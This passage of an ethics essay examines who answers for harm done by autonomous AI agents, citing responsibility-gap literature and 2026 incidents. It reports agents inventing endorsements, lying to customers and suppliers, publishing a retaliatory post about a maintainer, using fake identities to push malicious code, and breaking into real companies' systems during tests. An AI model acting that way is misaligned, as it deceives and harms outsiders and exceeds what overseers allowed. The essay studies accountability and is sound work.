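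One can accept this rule without settling whether agents have true agency. A person who writes to a stranger spends her own time and risks her reputation, which limits how many such letters people send. Agents have no comparable reason to hold back. In the same log entry that recorded the email to Pike as sent, Claude Opus 4.5 was already considering Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, as the next recipient.

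One objection to Willison's rule is that companies send automated emails without anyone thinking about each recipient, but somebody at the company has decided who goes on the mailing list and what the message says. The rule could therefore mean that a person must approve every message, or only that a person must decide in advance which people the agent may write to and why. Willison seems to want the stricter version, since he complains about the lack of "human review". Even the weaker version would have ruled out the Christmas emails, because "do random acts of kindness" doesn't limit who receives them.

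Rules about honesty do not answer his objection. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, reproduces an email from an agent that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The agent said it was an AI and had to follow rules against borrowing its operator's identity, forging documents and claiming to be human. An agent can misdescribe its instructions, so the email is weak evidence that these rules existed. If they did, the operator had taken precautions against deception but still left the agent free to decide that a stranger should spend time on its problem.

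### Blaming the agent

Some experimenters reply to complaints by saying that the agent acted on its own. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist who works in neurointensive care calls this "responsibility laundering" and sums it up as "It wasn't me. The agent/bot/system did it." The essay mainly argues against giving AI systems legal personhood, which it says would turn the excuse into official policy and produce harms that are "everyone's problem but nobody's fault". The Expert Group also rejects legal personality for machines, on the grounds that existing people and organisations can and should answer for the harm.

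In the essay's main example, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected a piece of code from an agent. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that portrayed his decision as prejudice. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted by itself with little oversight. This is a bad excuse even on the fault version, which blames experimenters for exactly that lack of oversight.

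To prevent such excuses, the essay proposes that every agent should have an "authority envelope", a statement of what the agent may do, to whom, with what data and when it must stop or ask. Permission to "use email" would be too vague. A publicly named "human-of-record" authorises the envelope, can switch the agent off at any time and remains answerable even if the agent acts outside it. This last condition makes the proposal closer to the strict version, because the experimenter couldn't escape responsibility by showing that her agent had disobeyed her. The essay also requires that the named person's authority be real, since a company might otherwise give the title to a junior employee who had no power to stop the project.

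Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described the same kind of evasion in 1996, when she warned that computers were eroding accountability. She returned to the subject with Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. In her account, people are accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they caused through faulty action. She identified four barriers to this. Many people build a system, so it is hard to tell whose action was faulty. Programmers treat bugs as inevitable. People blame the computer. And software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for what the products do.

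People can blame bugs for harm even when only one person could be at fault. Since everyone expects some bugs, nobody feels responsible for a particular one, and people come to accept the harm as the "consequence of a glorious technology for which we hold no one accountable". Experimenters can now use the facts their agents make up as the same kind of excuse. An experimenter who knows that all language models sometimes make things up has a reason to check her agent's emails, though she could also cite that fact to treat each false email as bad luck.

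Cooper and colleagues give the example of a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its engineers can excuse each mistake as part of the expected 6%, even though people decided to use a system with that error rate. Cooper and colleagues also point out that which errors count as inevitable changes over time, because once good tools for catching a bug exist, leaving it in is sloppy work.

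Nissenbaum compares blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet caused the injury but didn't intend anything. Her comparison is less convincing for an agent, because a bullet goes roughly where someone aimed it, and no one at Sage chose Rob Pike. That difference may well affect how much blame an experimenter deserves. But it doesn't make the agent a better target for complaints. As the Truthdig essay argues, an agent can produce an apology but can't repair the damage or bear a punishment.

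### Would strict responsibility deter useful research?

If experimenters have to answer for everything their agents do, some will stop experimenting. Binksmith told Willison's readers that Sage gives its agents email accounts to find out how well they can run a merchandise shop or organise an event, and they can't do either without contacting people. Companies would still sell agents if such experiments stopped, and the public might then learn about invented endorsements later, from a business with thousands of customers instead of a non-profit that publishes its logs.

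Suppose, for example, that an experiment would give a lab knowledge worth $5,000 to it. Sensible precautions cost $1,000, and even with them the agent will cause outsiders average losses of $6,000. Under the fault version, the lab pays only for the precautions, so it gains $4,000 and goes ahead, although the lab and the outsiders together lose $2,000. Under the strict version, the lab would also have to cover the outsiders' losses, so it cancels the experiment, which is the better outcome.

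Now suppose the lab would publish its findings, which are worth another $10,000 to everyone else. The experiment would then produce a net gain of $8,000. But the strict version still deters the lab, which would bear all the costs and receive only a third of the benefits.

This problem is real, but it doesn't justify making outsiders pay. If the public benefits from the research, a funder can include money for repair in the grant, or the companies that use the findings can contribute. The losses documented so far are far smaller than $6,000. Only a few dozen of the Village's emails to charities and journalists arrived, and Sage could have sent each recipient a correction in a day or two.

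Insurance could cover rarer and larger losses. The Expert Group considers compulsory insurance more suitable the more frequent or severe the possible harm is, and the less able the operator is to pay for it. It also suggests compensation funds for victims who have a valid claim but can't collect the money. An insurer would have reason to ask how an experimenter supervises her agent before quoting a price. However, insurers need to estimate how often things go wrong, and nobody has published reliable figures on how often agents mislead outsiders. Cover for a new kind of experiment might therefore be very expensive or unavailable.

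Experimenters can also begin with trials that expose fewer people. *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* calls for more tests that reflect real use, but its suggestions include closed test environments and programmes in which trusted testers try an agent under realistic conditions. Some falsehoods appear even in tests that involve no strangers. Brooks reports that, in what he calls a vending machine simulation, Andon Labs' agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

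A simulation can't show how a busy charity worker reacts to a false email. To find out, an experimenter could ask charities to agree in advance to receive messages from agents at some point over the next few months. The charities would probably be more suspicious than usual, so the results would be less realistic. Asking them first seems worth the loss of realism, at least until the experimenter knows how her agent tends to behave.

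### Careful and careless experimenters

Strict responsibility also seems unfair to careful people. It makes Ines, whose tested queue broke down, answer for the rolls just as if she had given her agent an email account and gone on holiday. It might also seem to leave her no reason to be careful.

She still has a financial reason, because every false email she stops is one she won't have to pay for. Cooper and colleagues support strict liability partly because, they argue, it encourages those best placed to prevent harm to take extraordinary care and moves the cost of bad luck away from victims. Their argument doesn't always support holding the experimenter liable, though, since a model developer or scaffold builder may be better placed to prevent a particular falsehood.

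Blaming Ines as much as someone who took no precautions would be unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, but anyone who separates blame from repair can combine the two versions. Everyone who runs an agent among outsiders owes them repair for the harm it does, but only careless experimenters deserve blame. This combination is easier to defend than either version alone, because Ines pays the baker for the rolls without being treated as if she did anything wrong.

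It works best when money can make up for the harm. Money could not have made up for the email to Pike, or for an hour that a charity worker spent on a fictitious endorsement if what she minds is having been fooled. In such cases a careful experimenter can still apologise, acknowledging the harm without admitting to carelessness. The Truthdig essay borrows the idea of "moral residue" from medicine, where doctors who have made a justified decision may still feel responsible for what it did to the patient.

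## The case that open-ended agents make lies unforeseeable

An experimenter can admit that she chose to run an agent and still deny that she is to blame for a particular falsehood, on the grounds that nobody could have predicted it. This unforeseeability defence relies on the common view that people deserve blame only for things they could control and knew about, or should have known about. With an open-ended agent, the experimenter seems to have neither knowledge nor control. She runs it to find out what it will do, so she can't list its emails in advance. She also lets it choose its own steps, so when it writes something false to a stranger, she hasn't decided that it should.

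The AI Village's emails about Heifer International show how plausible this case can be. The organisers might have guessed that agents promoting a website would exaggerate, but it is hard to believe anyone would have guessed that the agents would turn a charity's polite refusal into a claim of worldwide adoption.

Something is bound to go wrong in most projects involving other people, not only in experiments with AI agents. A head teacher who sends sixty pupils on work placements knows that one of them may well lie to an employer. If one does, hardly anyone blames her, provided she arranged the placements sensibly. She could have stopped the lie only if she had known which pupil would tell it, and to whom.

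Unlike the pupil, though, an agent can't take the blame. If it is also unfair to blame the experimenter, there may be nobody to blame.

### Matthias on learning machines

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* by Matthias (2004). He begins with the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, responsibility depends on the operating manual. A user who follows the manual can predict what the machine will do, so she is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, a man who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is.

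People with less control have less responsibility. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss. Society bears the cost of such accidents, for instance through taxes or insurance.

Matthias then turns to machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. His example is the lifts in an office tower, which have to keep learning because the traffic changes, for instance when there is a week-long conference on the 34th floor. They learn by trial and error, so the manufacturer can't remove all their errors. One day a lift leaves an executive waiting half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since the sale. The manufacturer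 may know that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly, but Matthias considers such figures useless here because they don't guarantee how any one lift will behave.

Software agents make the problem worse, because they act out of their creator's sight and he may not hear of a fault until much later. Often nobody can supervise a learning machine, because it is too fast or has information that its operator lacks. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be responsible for them. He considers it unrealistic to avoid this gap in responsibility by giving up learning machines, because tasks like traffic control and automated medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler machines.

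### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) argues for a responsibility gap by ruling out each candidate for blame. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, having correctly identified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden.

The programmers are not to blame if they took proper care and warned the buyers of the risk, because a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander who sent the aircraft isn't to blame either, if it really chose its own target. Putting the machine on trial would be pointless, because only something that can suffer can be punished. Sparrow likens such machines to child soldiers, who are not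 fully under their commanders' control but are too young to be fully responsible for what they do.

His defence of the commander depends on what "autonomous" means. If it means only that nobody can reliably predict what the weapon will do, he accepts that using it is like firing long-range artillery. A shell may land off target, and the officer who ordered the shot took that risk. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still of this type.

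Sparrow treats a gap in responsibility as a reason not to go ahead. He holds that a just war requires someone to be answerable for the deaths in it, and concludes that armies should not use weapons if nobody can be answerable for the deaths they cause. By the same argument, an experimenter would have a reason not to run her agent if nobody could be answerable for its lies. But a principle about killing doesn't obviously extend to false emails, and few people would forbid an activity merely because it might produce a false statement that was nobody's fault.

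### What carries over to an agent that sends email

Unlike the lifts, the language model in an agent usually stays the same while the agent runs, but the text it receives changes, including its own notes and messages from other agents. Matthias contrasts neural networks, whose stored information nobody can read, with older programs, whose facts and rules a person can inspect and correct. An agent combines the two. Nobody can tell what the model will write next by looking inside it, but its notes are in plain English. An organiser could have found the contradiction about Heifer by searching Opus 4.1's notes.

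Matthias's point about agents acting out of sight applies well here. Kapoor and colleagues learned of the made-up phone number on Apple's form only when they reviewed the logs. But they could have reviewed them sooner, whereas the Mars technician could not have shortened the radio delay.

His claim that supervision is often impossible is much less convincing here, because a person can read most emails in under a minute. Sparrow expects human approval to disappear from some kinds of combat because pilots will have too little time to decide. Thanking Rob Pike was not that urgent. Experimenters who limit their supervision to observe what agents do have a respectable scientific reason, but they have chosen to give up some control.

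There is also less need for these agents than for the program Matthias discusses, which looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Patients there might otherwise get no diagnosis at all, whereas the charities would have managed well without the Village's emails.

It is also doubtful whether today's agents are autonomous in Sparrow's stronger sense, which requires them to act on goals of their own. The Village's organisers set the agents' goals, and it is as unclear whether the agents have any others as whether they have beliefs. For now they resemble artillery, which people aim without controlling exactly where each shell lands, though the agents' results vary more widely.

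### How experimenters have described their surprise

Binksmith of the AI Village told Willison's readers that the reaction to the Christmas emails was "more negative than we would have predicted". The reaction surprised him, but he didn't claim that the emails themselves were unforeseeable. He could hardly have done so, because Tekofsky had described the earlier ones a month before. He explained that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the organisers "haven't really grappled with what to do about this behaviour until now". Not having dealt with the behaviour yet doesn't mean they couldn't have foreseen it.

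The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, came closer to using the defence. In July 2026, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and one of them used fake identities to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The institute's *Incident Report* (2026) says the agents' conduct reached "an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The institute had given the agents internet access to download tools and had not expected them to use it to target people. It also hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people, because the need for such an instruction had not been clear with earlier models.

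AISI nevertheless accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit this judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is now restricting access and introducing live monitoring. Sage had also changed its practice after the Christmas emails, and conceded that it had probably been slow to do so.

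### Ignorance that is someone's fault

Ignorance excuses people only if they aren't to blame for being ignorant. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes "tracing" theories, citing Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) among other works. On these theories, a person can be responsible for something she couldn't control if it traces back to an earlier act that she could. The earlier act is called "benighting", because it leaves the person in the dark. Suppose a landlord throws away every reminder to have his boiler checked, so he doesn't know it is leaking on the night his tenants fall ill. On a tracing theory, he can be responsible even though he could do nothing about the leak that night, because he could have had the boiler checked when the reminders came.

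Some of an experimenter's ignorance is unavoidable, because she can only learn how an agent behaves with strangers by letting it meet some. But she could fix much of it in an afternoon by reading last week's emails or what other experimenters have published. The Village's organisers have less excuse for the thirtieth invented endorsement than for the first, because by the thirtieth anyone who opened the sent folder would probably have seen the pattern. AISI says its surprise in July also stemmed from a risk judgment it had left in place too long.

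Tracing blame for ignorance back to an earlier failure to look can go too far, because people could have avoided almost any ignorance by reading something, and warning signs look clearer after an accident. A fair test is whether a sensible person in the experimenter's position would have looked, given what was at stake for other people. Under this test, the defence that a lie or harm was unforeseeable covers only what such a person wouldn't have found.

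Experimenters also have trouble pleading ignorance if they ran the agent to find out what it would do. A cook who serves poisonous mushrooms has an excuse if she had good reason to think they were safe, but not if she couldn't identify them and served them to see what would happen, even if she had no idea which guest would fall ill. Experimenters usually fall between these two cases, because false emails seldom do comparable harm and an agent may have behaved well in tests. But the more an experimenter insists that nobody can predict her agent, the more she sounds like the cook who served mushrooms she couldn't identify.

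### Control over the risk

Himmelreich grants that responsibility requires control, but argues that a commander still controls something when an autonomous weapon picks its own targets. His argument doesn't rely on tracing.

On his definition, she controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would occur in none of them without that order. Suppose she sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular column of soldiers. She didn't control that outcome, because in a similar situation the drone might have bombed another target or none. But she did control whether anyone in the region faced a risk of being bombed, because no one would have faced that risk without her order.

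Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of his two prisoners at random. The killer has no control over which prisoner dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A well-meant experiment is more like a mountain rescue in which a commander, knowing the danger, sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. The commander may not deserve blame, but she has to answer for her decision to take the risk, and may owe an apology.

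Sage likewise had no control over whether Haiku 4.5 would tell a journalist that healthcare organisations had adopted a puzzle game, but it did control whether any journalist was exposed to that risk. This also suggests a better use for the figures that Matthias dismissed. A manufacturer can't predict from a failure rate which lift will strand an executive, but he needs the rate to decide whether to sell the lifts.

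Himmelreich's argument defeats the claim that nobody had any relevant control, but it proves less than a critic of Sage might want, because it makes the experimenter answerable for running the agent rather than for the particular lie. He says that whether she is also to blame depends on such things as her evidence and whether she was negligent or reckless. He thinks a commander can foresee that a weapon will sometimes choose the wrong target, because neither people nor machines are perfect at telling targets apart. How much an experimenter can foresee about an agent's lies without knowing their content depends partly on the evidence.

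Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want to scale back or ban AI and with optimists who look for ways to bridge the gap. Kiener (2025) also thinks "gap" is the wrong word, and argues that many people are responsible for the same harm.

Sometimes no one is to blame, as when the email queue fails although Ines has tested it and Tom is watching. But a burst water pipe can also leave its victims with no one to blame, so Tigard seems right that the technology doesn't make the difference. Victims can still have someone to ask even when no one is to blame. In the email case, the baker can find out who ran the agent by replying to the email.

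### Four gaps, and whether to welcome them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias and Sparrow describe only one of four gaps, the culpability gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their actions to one another, for example because they relied on a system they don't understand. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public agency. In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system aren't sufficiently aware of their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it.

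Surprise may excuse an experimenter from blame, but she still has to explain herself afterwards. Sage can explain a good deal because it keeps detailed logs, though Tekofsky couldn't be certain why Opus 4.1 ignored its own notes. As a public body, AISI owed citizens an account of what happened, and it published one. Experimenters can remedy gaps in their explanations by keeping good records and being willing to show them to people.

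When experimenters are surprised because they never considered the strangers involved, the problem is a lack of active responsibility, which better records won't solve. Binksmith's remark that the organisers hadn't grappled with the emails fits this description. A simple remedy would be to require someone to ask, before each new goal, who the agents are likely to contact and whether those people would want to hear from them.

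Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn that when people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to prevent harm and victims are less likely to be compensated. This is a good reason to be strict about the defence. If any surprise counted as an excuse, an experimenter would have an incentive to skip tests and leave logs unread, because knowing less would give her more excuses.

Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome. A tragic choice is one in which every option involves a serious moral loss. If two patients need the last bed in a hospital, letting a machine decide might be a mercy, because no doctor would have to carry the blame. Even if that is right for hospitals, it doesn't apply to unplanned falsehoods, because the agents could have left the made-up player numbers out of their emails without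 making anyone worse off.

### Blame and repair after a real surprise

The defence excuses some experimenters from blame for some falsehoods. Suppose Ines has tested her agent on colleagues for months, reading every transcript and correcting every fault she found. She then lets it phone a village hall to book a room. It tells the caretaker that the fire brigade wants the back gate left open overnight. The agent had never before invented an order from a public authority, and nobody Ines consulted had heard of an agent doing so. The caretaker leaves the gate open and someone steals his bicycle.

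It would be unfair to blame Ines for the lie, unless she was wrong to let the agent phone strangers at all, but the caretaker still has no bicycle. If Ines couldn't foresee the lie, he was even less able to, since she at least knew she was running something she couldn't fully predict. So even if the lie's unforeseeability excuses her from blame, it gives no reason to leave him with the loss.

Matthias might disagree, because he treats moral responsibility and legal liability together and concludes that neither applies when nobody could predict what the machine would do. But in his own example of the Mars vehicle, nobody is at fault and someone still pays, so liability can apply without moral responsibility. He would spread such costs across society, but no public fund covers bicycles lost because of what an AI agent said. Until one does, either Ines or the caretaker has to bear the cost.

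The experimenter could accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever a military robot does. Such an agreement can commit the experimenter to paying, which is what the caretaker needs, even though it can't make her guilty of something she had no way of knowing.

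Even responsibility for open-ended risks needs some limit, but Himmelreich leaves open how improbable an outcome can be and still belong to the risk a person took. The duty to repair harm raises the same difficulty. Ines should probably replace the bicycle, because leaving the gate open made theft more likely. If the thief then rides it into a parked car, few people would expect her to pay for the damage to the car.

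## The case for dividing blame among developers, builders and experimenters

So far, Ines alone has been responsible for whatever her agents told people. But she didn't train the language model, and in many experiments one company writes the scaffold and another sets up the test. People who would divide the blame hold each party responsible for what it controlled. On their view, an experimenter who sets a careless goal is still to blame for it when the model makes things up, and the developer is still to blame for the model.

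In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw, the program Kapoor and colleagues used for their app. The paper describes two parties that shape such an agent: the company that supplies the model, through training and built-in constraints, and the agent's owner, through instruction files, tool permissions and settings. OpenClaw's design is a reason to count the scaffold builder as a third. By default, OpenClaw can reach every file and credential on a personal computer, and it lets an agent rewrite its own operating instructions. Owners can restrict this, but many will never open the settings.

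### A duty for each party

The table bases each party's duty on what that party controls and knows. An evaluation contractor is a firm that sets up a test for someone else.

| Party | What it controls | What it is well placed to know | Matching duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, built-in filters, and whether testers may switch those filters off | How often the model makes things up or deceives people in the developer's own tests | Train against this, and warn customers and testers about what remains |
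| Scaffold builder | Memory, permissions and default settings | What the agent's notes leave out, and what it can do if the owner changes nothing | Keep original documents beside summaries, and start with narrow permissions |
| Experimenter | Goal, accounts, contacts and supervision | Who the outsiders are and what the agent has already sent them | Limit contacts, read messages, step in and correct |
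| Evaluation contractor | Configuration of the test | Whether the set-up matches what the client and the model believe about it | Check the barriers before each run, and report faults at once |

Suppose Ines asks an agent to book a hall for a first-aid course. She hires a testing firm to set up an email account restricted to twenty hall managers who have agreed to take part, but the firm forgets to switch the restriction on. Ines gives the agent a letter in which a health charity offers to consider paying for the hall. When the scaffold prompts the agent to shorten its notes, the agent changes "will consider paying" to "paying". It then writes to Mrs Okafor, who is not one of the twenty. It tells her that the charity will pay £300 and that its treasurer, Karen Lowe, confirmed this on Tuesday, though the charity has nobody by that name. Mrs Okafor turns away a birthday party that would have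 paid £300, and the charity pays her nothing.

The developer is responsible for the model inventing Karen Lowe, because nothing in the notes prompted it to. If the developer knew that its model invents named contacts and told nobody, it is also responsible for failing to warn customers. If it did warn them, Ines has less excuse for not looking the treasurer up. The scaffold builder is responsible for a memory that kept the conclusion but discarded the letter. The testing firm didn't make the email false, but its mistake sent the email to a stranger instead of a volunteer who was expecting nonsense. Ines could have caught that mistake in five minutes by sending a trial message to an address off the list, and she could have read the email before it went out.

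One party's blame doesn't shrink when another turns out to have been careless too, so it is slightly misleading to talk of dividing blame. If two lifeguards both wander off, each is as negligent as if the other had stayed. The £300 does have to be divided, because Mrs Okafor should get it only once and somebody has to decide who pays how much.

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of finding the responsible person among many government officials "the problem of many hands". The table makes this easier because it focuses on what each party could have changed instead of who wrote the email. It helps less when two parties each think the other is doing a task.

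### The developers' replies to AISI

When AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in its hacking test had used fake identities against real people, the agents' developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, both pointed to the test conditions. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI’s agents created fake online profiles to target real people* quotes Anthropic as saying the prompts "did not impose any specific restrictions on how the internet should be used". Anthropic said this, together with the removal of safeguards, made the conditions unlike those of any of its products. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, said the conditions "do not reflect ordinary use".

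Both statements are true, and AISI had said much the same about itself. They put the blame on the experimenter, who controls access and instructions. But AISI could switch off the developers' filters only because it was a trusted testing partner, so the developers had accepted that their models would sometimes run without filters. The filters are also separate from the model's training, which AISI had relied on to keep the agents from deceiving people. Neither statement explains why the training didn't prevent the deception.

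AISI's figures suggest that the model mattered as well as the conditions. Agents went beyond the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, in 1 of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and in none of the 44 runs with five other models. The comparison is rough because some runs had faulty prompts, later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind, and weaker models may have lacked the skill to try. Even so, one would not expect permissive conditions alone to produce so large a difference.

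Experts quoted by Scientific American also disagree about what to focus on. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses the human decisions behind the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, points out that similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, although they all have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. If nobody yet knows how to train models not to behave this way, developers deserve less blame for the behaviour but have a stronger duty to warn people who run the models without filters.

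### Four companies and one contractor

In a group of earlier incidents, Anthropic was both the developer and the experimenter, so it couldn't blame a separate experimenter. Irregular, an Israeli firm, had built hacking tests for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden information. The test environment was supposed to be offline but wasn't, and models from all four companies broke into the systems of real organisations. These incidents were break-ins rather than false emails, but the companies' statements about them show in unusual detail how developers and contractors assign blame.

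Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) attributes the incidents to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", Irregular. Anthropic's prompts had told Claude it had no internet access. In the most serious case, Irregular had given a fictional target the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of that company's data. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the model's values. It also admitted it could have checked the connections and watched the logs, and said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

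The word "misunderstanding" leaves open whose job it was to make sure the test was offline. An anonymous source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* said that the environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If that is right, somebody connected the environments on purpose, and "misconfiguration", the word Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all used, poorly describes what went wrong.

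In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) moved some of the blame from the set-up to its models. It had found a fourth incident, from January, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now said that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and pursued the task even when this could do harm. To test this, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and edited the evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in its training, and its tests before release had not revealed the problem.

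Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, object that calling a model "willing" to do harm implies intent and may mislead people. Such language could help a company blame its agent, but in this case it probably puts more blame on Anthropic, which trained the model. The finding doesn't clear the contractor either, since Anthropic still believes none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

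Meta said less about its own part. Its statement in CTech said that a "misconfiguration by Irregular" had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". Meta learned of the break-in only when Irregular told it. In a letter of 7 August, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta what instructions it had given the model, who may approve a test with weakened safeguards, whether any staff were watching, and when Meta had told the victim. Meta controlled all of these things or could have found them out. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta had promised a "full retrospective".

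Google confirmed its incidents only in September, about seven weeks after Irregular told it about them. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, as saying that the three breaches show the importance of training models "to act responsibly" and that the model stopped each time. According to Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test*, Google did not consider the behaviour misalignment or think it needed public disclosure, because safety mechanisms had stopped the model. But the model had already got into one company with a guessed password and used other companies' credentials to enter more systems. Google's statements don't make clear what the model saw before it stopped.

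Irregular argues that there was only one incident, according to The Record, because the activity came "from a single evaluation scenario" and the cases were "not materially separate incidents". That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. The contractor's share of the blame depends partly on whether it made one mistake over a few days or left the same fault in place for months across several clients' tests. Anthropic's incidents date back to January and Google's happened in May, which suggests the latter.

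Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, says that one faulty test environment would be a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four companies separately losing control of their models would be evidence of what the models can do. Both descriptions seem partly right, because the faulty environment let the models out, but the models behaved differently once they were on the real internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that AISI's test and the developers' tests were alike in that nobody was monitoring them. Irregular and its clients could each have watched the runs, and each may have assumed the other was watching.

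### Blaming the nearest person or the best-known name

When many people contribute to a failure, the one closest to it often gets most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots lost control. Blaming only the pilots overlooks the designers and managers who had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

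A human assistant may have to approve 300 emails an hour from an AI agent, too many for anyone to fact-check. If a false one gets through, his name is on the approval, but he deserves blame only for what he had the time, information and authority to stop.

Outsiders can become crumple zones too. If the volunteer in AISI's test had accepted the agent's malicious code, people whose computers it infected might well have blamed him, because his approval would have been the last human decision before the harm.

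In the Rob Pike case, some people blamed Anthropic rather than Sage because the agent had signed its email as Claude. One could fairly ask Anthropic why its model was so ready to write to strangers. But Sage had given the agent its goal and email account, and only Sage could have sent a correction the same afternoon. An agent's signature should therefore give the experimenter's name and a contact address before it mentions the model.

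### Tracing an agent to its owner

Some agents give no name, or a false one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains why such agents are hard to trace. The victim sees the agent's messages but not the account behind them. The company that hosts the model has logs linking every exchange to a customer account, but can't tell which exchange led to the complaint. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the traffic. The companies made the connection only when their investigations converged.

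Chocron and colleagues propose planting a marker, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read. Suppose an agent keeps writing to a shop about a refund. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, sends a reply containing an unusual reference code. The agent passes the reply to its language model, so the code appears in the logs of the company hosting the model. The authorised body gives the company the code and the time of the reply, and the company searches its logs from that period to find the account.

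In tests where the agent's owner wasn't trying to hide, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation. Markers on web pages sometimes disappeared when another model condensed the page first. An owner who wants to hide can remove markers deliberately by having software reword everything before it reaches the model. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues plant a combination of traits instead, such as the writer's mood or conversational habits. With five traits, they recovered 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. General rewording reduced recovery to 83.1%. When the software knew the list of possible traits and rewrote each one it found, recovery fell to 19.2%.

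With an error rate of 1.5%, if 10,000 conversations are under way during the period searched, about 150 innocent ones will match, so the search produces a list of suspects that someone still has to check. The conversations in the tests were synthetic, and real ones may be harder to tell apart. The method also works only if the agent is still running and reading messages, and it doesn't work if the owner runs the model on their own computers. Even a correct match may reveal only part of what happened, since the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, used models from several companies.

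### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 already divides duties by role. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. The company behind the language model has separate duties, including giving technical information to firms that build on it. When an experimenter buys in an agent, the scaffold builder would normally be the provider and the experimenter the deployer. Sage, which fills both roles in the AI Village, would have both sets of duties. The Act has no separate role for an evaluation contractor. It also exempts most systems released under free and open-source licences, and that exemption would cover many scaffolds.

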